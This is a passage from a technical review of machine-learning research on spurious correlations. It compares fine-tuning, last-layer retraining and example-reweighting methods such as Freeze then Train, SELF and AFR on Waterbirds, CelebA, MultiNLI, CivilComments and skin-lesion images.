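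Fine-tuning contributed more on the other image datasets, improving every network tested on CelebA, satellite images and chest X-rays. The largest difference we can calculate is for a ResNet-50 on CelebA, where Kirichenko and colleagues got 73.1% from frozen ImageNet features and 88.3% after fine-tuning. The gap was smaller with stronger pretraining. A ConvNeXt XLarge pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 88.3% on CelebA without fine-tuning, and the best of all the fine-tuned networks reached 92.2%.

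The paper also compares pretraining strategies by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 from five sets of starting weights and then refitting the last layer. One set was random, one came from supervised training on ImageNet, and three came from methods that learn from ImageNet images without labels (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins). Supervised pretraining worked best overall, with the label-free methods close behind. Random weights did poorly on Waterbirds and the satellite images, but were much closer to the rest on CelebA. For BERT on MultiNLI, pretraining was again crucial, while the choice of pretraining text mattered less.

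Among the 78 networks tested on Waterbirds and the 78 on CelebA, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after refitting, and the relationship was close to linear. Transformers and convolutional networks followed the same trend. On the chest X-rays, however, refitting the last layer often made little difference.

### When fine-tuning makes the features worse

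In the experiments so far, fine-tuning improved the features or barely changed them. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) found that fine-tuning can also damage the features when the core feature is noisier than the shortcut. A feature's noise is, roughly, how often it disagrees with the training label. For the shortcut this is 1 − p, or 5% on Waterbirds. For the core feature it is the share of wrong labels, which they take to be zero on Waterbirds.

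Their theory uses regression with a two-layer linear network. Let z be the core signal. The label is z plus noise with variance σ_c², and the shortcut is the label plus noise with variance σ_s². The prediction with the lowest training error gives the core feature the weight

α = σ_s² / (σ_c² + σ_s²)

and gives the shortcut the remaining 1 − α. If the two noises are equal, the network uses both features equally. If the core feature has four times the variance of the shortcut's noise, its weight is only 0.2.

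Suppose that the representation has room for only this one mixture. In the test data, the shortcut has lost its connection with the label and consists of noise. Retraining the last layer can rescale the mixture but can't separate its parts. To restore the core signal to full size, the new layer has to divide by α, which multiplies the shortcut's noise by

(1 − α) / α = σ_c² / σ_s²

The variance of that amplified noise is σ_c⁴/σ_s². Adding the unavoidable error σ_c² gives a total of

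σ_c² × (1 + σ_c²/σ_s²)

If the core noise has a quarter of the shortcut's variance, retraining gets within 25% of the lowest possible error. Ye and colleagues prove the same bound for networks with more capacity, given smaller core noise and unlimited data and training time. When the core noise is larger, their lower bound shows that the error can remain far above the minimum. Both results depend on how reliable the features are in the training data and don't address which one the network learned first.

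To test this, they flipped some Waterbirds labels while holding the shortcut's noise at 5%. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, refitted its last layer and tested it on correctly labelled images. They divided the images into only two groups, by background, so these worst-group accuracies are not comparable with the ones above:

| Wrong labels | 0% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
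| Pretrained features, never fine-tuned | 93.2% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 93.1% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 95.0% | 92.8% | 90.8% | 87.6% |
| Freeze then Train | 94.5% | 92.9% | 92.8% | 92.4% |

Fine-tuning stopped helping at about the point where the core feature became noisier than the shortcut, as the theory predicts. The theory's prediction was less accurate on CelebA. Ye and colleagues removed some of its images to bring the shortcut's noise to about 6%, but fine-tuning still helped by half a point when 10% of the labels were wrong.

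Freeze then Train is a remedy that keeps the labels from influencing some of the pretrained features. It compresses the pretrained representation by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which examples vary most. These compressed features stay frozen and make up a quarter of the new representation. A second copy of the pretrained network is fine-tuned as usual and supplies the other three quarters. The last layer can then use both sets of features.

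Just Train Twice's accuracy after refitting fell from 93.3% with correct labels to 78.6% when 10% of the labels were wrong, presumably because many of the errors it emphasizes were mislabelled majority examples.

### Frozen features and a skewed last layer

Decodable features don't protect a model whose last layer comes from skewed data. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* fits linear classifiers to frozen features, first on ordinary Waterbirds training data and then on balanced data. The worst-group accuracies were:

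| Frozen network | Skewed data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 82.9% |
| RegNetY | 83.5% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 94.6% |

Balancing the data adds 23 points for the ResNet-50 but only 6 for DINOv2, so the last layer depends less on balanced data when the pretrained features are strong.

In *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) tested a wider range of frozen networks on the skewed data. Of the networks pretrained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had the best worst-group accuracy, at 69.7%, while the much deeper ResNet-152 reached 67.1%. Networks pretrained on SWAG, a collection of images labelled by their hashtags, scored between 75% and 84%. After further fine-tuning of the SWAG networks on ImageNet, the largest transformer, ViT-H/14, reached 90.1%.

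That is slightly above the 89.2% that Mehta and colleagues cite for group DRO with a ResNet-50, but it comes from a much larger network with much broader pretraining. They also used group labels in the validation set to choose the learning rate and weight decay, which may partly explain why their frozen ResNet-50 did nine points better than the one in the table. In the two-number model, broader pretraining seems to have made the bird more available relative to the background.

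A last layer can favour the shortcut even without training on the task. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) classified Waterbirds images with CLIP, using only the class names, and got a worst-group accuracy of only 35.2%.

They also looked for shortcuts that a new last layer picks up during training. They trained a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features, with its weights initialized from the class names, and checked which unrelated concepts the weights had moved towards. On ImageNet, the weights for "fire truck" had moved towards firefighters. They then generated 1,000 pictures of peafowl and 1,000 of peafowl with firefighters. A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet recognized all the peafowl in the first set but only 5.3% in the second. It labelled 93.4% of the second set as fire trucks.

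Deep Feature Reweighting can correct such a shortcut only if someone knows about it and has images where it fails. ImageNet's validation set has about 50 images per class, so it is unlikely to contain many peafowl with firefighters. Păduraru and colleagues make the same point about methods that look for shortcuts in validation errors.

### Skin lesions and coloured patches

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) got mixed results when they used Deep Feature Reweighting to classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. In the training data, 46% of the benign images show a coloured patch on the patient's skin, while no malignant image does. For validation and testing, they filled this missing group by pasting patches onto malignant images.

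| Group | Standard fine-tuning | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before retraining, and that group's accuracy rose by 21 points. But retraining made benign lesions without a patch the new worst group. By the definition we have been using, worst-group accuracy rose by only 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%.

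Much of the change may have little to do with the patches. Before retraining, the network was about equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a patch, so patches can't have caused most of its mistakes on them. Malignant lesions made up only 12% of the training images, and a last layer fitted to balanced data will predict that class more often. That would explain why accuracy rose on malignant lesions and fell on benign ones. It wouldn't explain why accuracy became so much higher with a patch than without one in both classes. Perhaps the new layer learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

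Le and colleagues also found that retraining gave a weight of zero to 96% of the neurons in the representation (65% on Waterbirds), including many that responded mainly to patches. But some of the neurons it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, though Le and colleagues caution that the activation maps they relied on may not be accurate. Retraining can reweight such a neuron but can't change what it responds to, although other neurons might cancel the unwanted part of its response. In the parity experiments, separate neurons carried the core feature and the shortcut, which made the two easier to reweight.

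### Retraining without group labels

Balancing the classes is the simplest alternative when the groups aren't labelled. It worked nearly as well as balancing the groups on CivilComments but much worse on CelebA. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues got 92.6% with class balancing and 92.4% with group balancing. However, each class in the Waterbirds validation set already has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups.

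A fairer test uses only the original training set. LaBonte and colleagues trained the network on 95% of it and refitted the last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes in both steps. Compared with class-balanced training on the full set, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments. It stayed at about 72% on Waterbirds, where a random 5% of the training set contains about three waterbirds on land. On MultiNLI, whose classes were already balanced, it fell from 67.4% to 64.4%.

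Finding even some of the minority examples would be worthwhile, because a few more can raise worst-group accuracy substantially. In another experiment, LaBonte and colleagues refitted a CelebA model on 368 images and varied how many showed blond men, replacing those they removed with blond women. Worst-group accuracy was 61.1% with about 2 blond men, 78.2% with 23 and 88.7% with 92.

### Disagreement between an early and a final model

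LaBonte and colleagues' method for finding such examples, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), doesn't assume that the shortcut was learned first. In its main version, they fine-tune a network as usual and save a copy partway through. They run the saved copy and the final model on held-out examples and select the 20, 100 or 500 on which the predictions differ most. They then obtain class labels for these examples and continue training the final model's last layer on them, with balanced classes.

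A short proof shows why disagreement should be larger on minority examples. For a given example, let c be the value of the core feature, s the value of the shortcut and r the contribution of everything else. Each model computes

f = α·c + β·s + r

The proof assumes that the two models share the same features and the same r, and that α + β is the same for both. If the final model gives the shortcut δ more weight than the early model does, it must give the core feature δ less. Subtracting one output from the other leaves

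f(final) − f(early) = δ × (s − c)

On a majority example, c and s have the same sign, so the distance between them is the difference of their sizes. On a minority example they have opposite signs, so the distance is the sum of their sizes. For two examples whose features have the same sizes, disagreement is therefore greater on the minority example by

2 × |δ| × (the smaller of |c| and |s|)

The result depends only on the size of δ, so it is the same whether the final model relies on the shortcut more or less than the other model. If the two models weight the features identically, δ is zero and their disagreement provides no information.

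Because α + β is fixed, the theorem in effect compares two models that are equally confident on majority examples. That isn't true very early in training. In the two-number model with equally strong features and p = 0.95, where errors are uninformative, the majority margin at t = 1 is 0.15 below its final value and the minority margin is 0.90 below, so disagreement clearly separates the two groups. At t = 0.1, the gaps are 0.83 and 0.99, so the groups are much harder to tell apart. Disagreement can work when pretraining causes the core feature to be learned first, but the early model must have had time to learn the majority examples.

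### Finding the minority examples is not always enough

LaBonte and colleagues compared disagreement with other ways of selecting held-out examples. The CivilComments results were the most surprising:

| Selected comments | Worst group's share | Selected comments right after retraining | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7% | 91.1% | 80.5% |
| Final model's errors | 51% | 0.4% | 62.7% |
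| Early model's errors | 37% | 1.1% | 65.8% |
| Disagreement when dropping random neurons | 13% | 50.9% | 69.9% |
| Disagreement between early and final model | 24% | 58.1% | 79.1% |

Using the early model's errors to select comments raised the worst group's share of the selection from 7% to 37%, more than the 25% needed for balance. Yet worst-group accuracy was nearly 15 points lower than with randomly selected comments. The retrained model still misclassified almost all the selected errors, and LaBonte and colleagues conclude that it couldn't have fitted them without changing its features.

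Retraining can still improve worst-group accuracy when the model fails to fit the selected examples. On MultiNLI, the retrained model got none of the early model's errors right, but selecting those errors gave a worst-group accuracy of 73.3%, the highest of any method. Retraining on the whole held-out set with balanced classes gave 64.7%.

Random selection's success on CivilComments fits the earlier evidence that class balance accounts for most of the gain there. Random selection also did well on CelebA, reaching 80.2%, compared with 73.7% for retraining on the whole held-out set with balanced classes. This suggests that briefly adjusting the existing last layer on a small set helps by itself, although the random results varied widely between runs.

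Selecting images on which the early and final models disagreed reached 83.9% on CelebA. Blond men made up only 2% of the selected images, barely more than in the held-out set, so the theorem can't explain much of that result. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that disagreement finds examples about which the model is uncertain, while high-loss errors are often the hardest or noisiest examples.

### Weighting by the final model's mistakes

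Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) uses errors too, but it takes them from a fully trained model. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, are a different group from the Qiu and colleagues of the parity experiments. They set aside 20% of the training set, fine-tune a network on the rest until it converges, and then retrain its last layer on the part they set aside. Each example receives a weight proportional to

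exp(−γ × q) / (number of examples in its class)

where q is the probability that the network gave to the correct label and γ sets how strongly mistakes count. With γ = 4.4, an example with q = 0.02 gets about 68 times the weight of one from the same class with q = 0.98. On Waterbirds, this value gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight. A further penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

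Unlike Just Train Twice, AFR doesn't have to stop training its first model early, because it weights only examples that the network wasn't trained on. It needs a final model that still does worse on minority examples, whichever feature it learned first. AFR adds about 6% to standard training time, compared with about 205% for Just Train Twice.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
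| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% |
| SELF, early and final model disagree | 93.0% | 83.9% | 70.7% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

SELF has an advantage on Waterbirds because it retrains on validation images, whose backgrounds are balanced within each class, while AFR uses only the skewed training set. The table leaves out CivilComments because the papers divide it into groups differently. All four methods use some group labels to choose their settings. On Waterbirds, AFR needed only five labelled validation images to get nearly its full improvement, while Deep Feature Reweighting overfitted when trained on only those five.

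AFR does less well on CelebA because the network also makes mistakes on blond women, who far outnumber blond men. A small γ gives blond men too little weight, and a large one reduces accuracy on people who aren't blond. With group-balanced weights, the same procedure reached 86%, so the features were good enough. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to choose weights that would balance the groups, using only the first model's predictions and the true labels. It couldn't balance them on CelebA either, which suggests the predictions don't contain enough information to separate blond men from other difficult examples.

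Later work has continued to look for corrections that require fewer resources. *Project Probe Aggregate Efficient Fine Tuning for Group Robustness* (2025), described earlier, removes the class directions from CLIP's features. It is one of several methods that adjust only a small part of a large pretrained model, such as an added adapter or a projection layer, without group labels for the training set. Sun and Troitskii's 2026 method edits the fine-tuned weights directly, so it doesn't need to search for minority examples.
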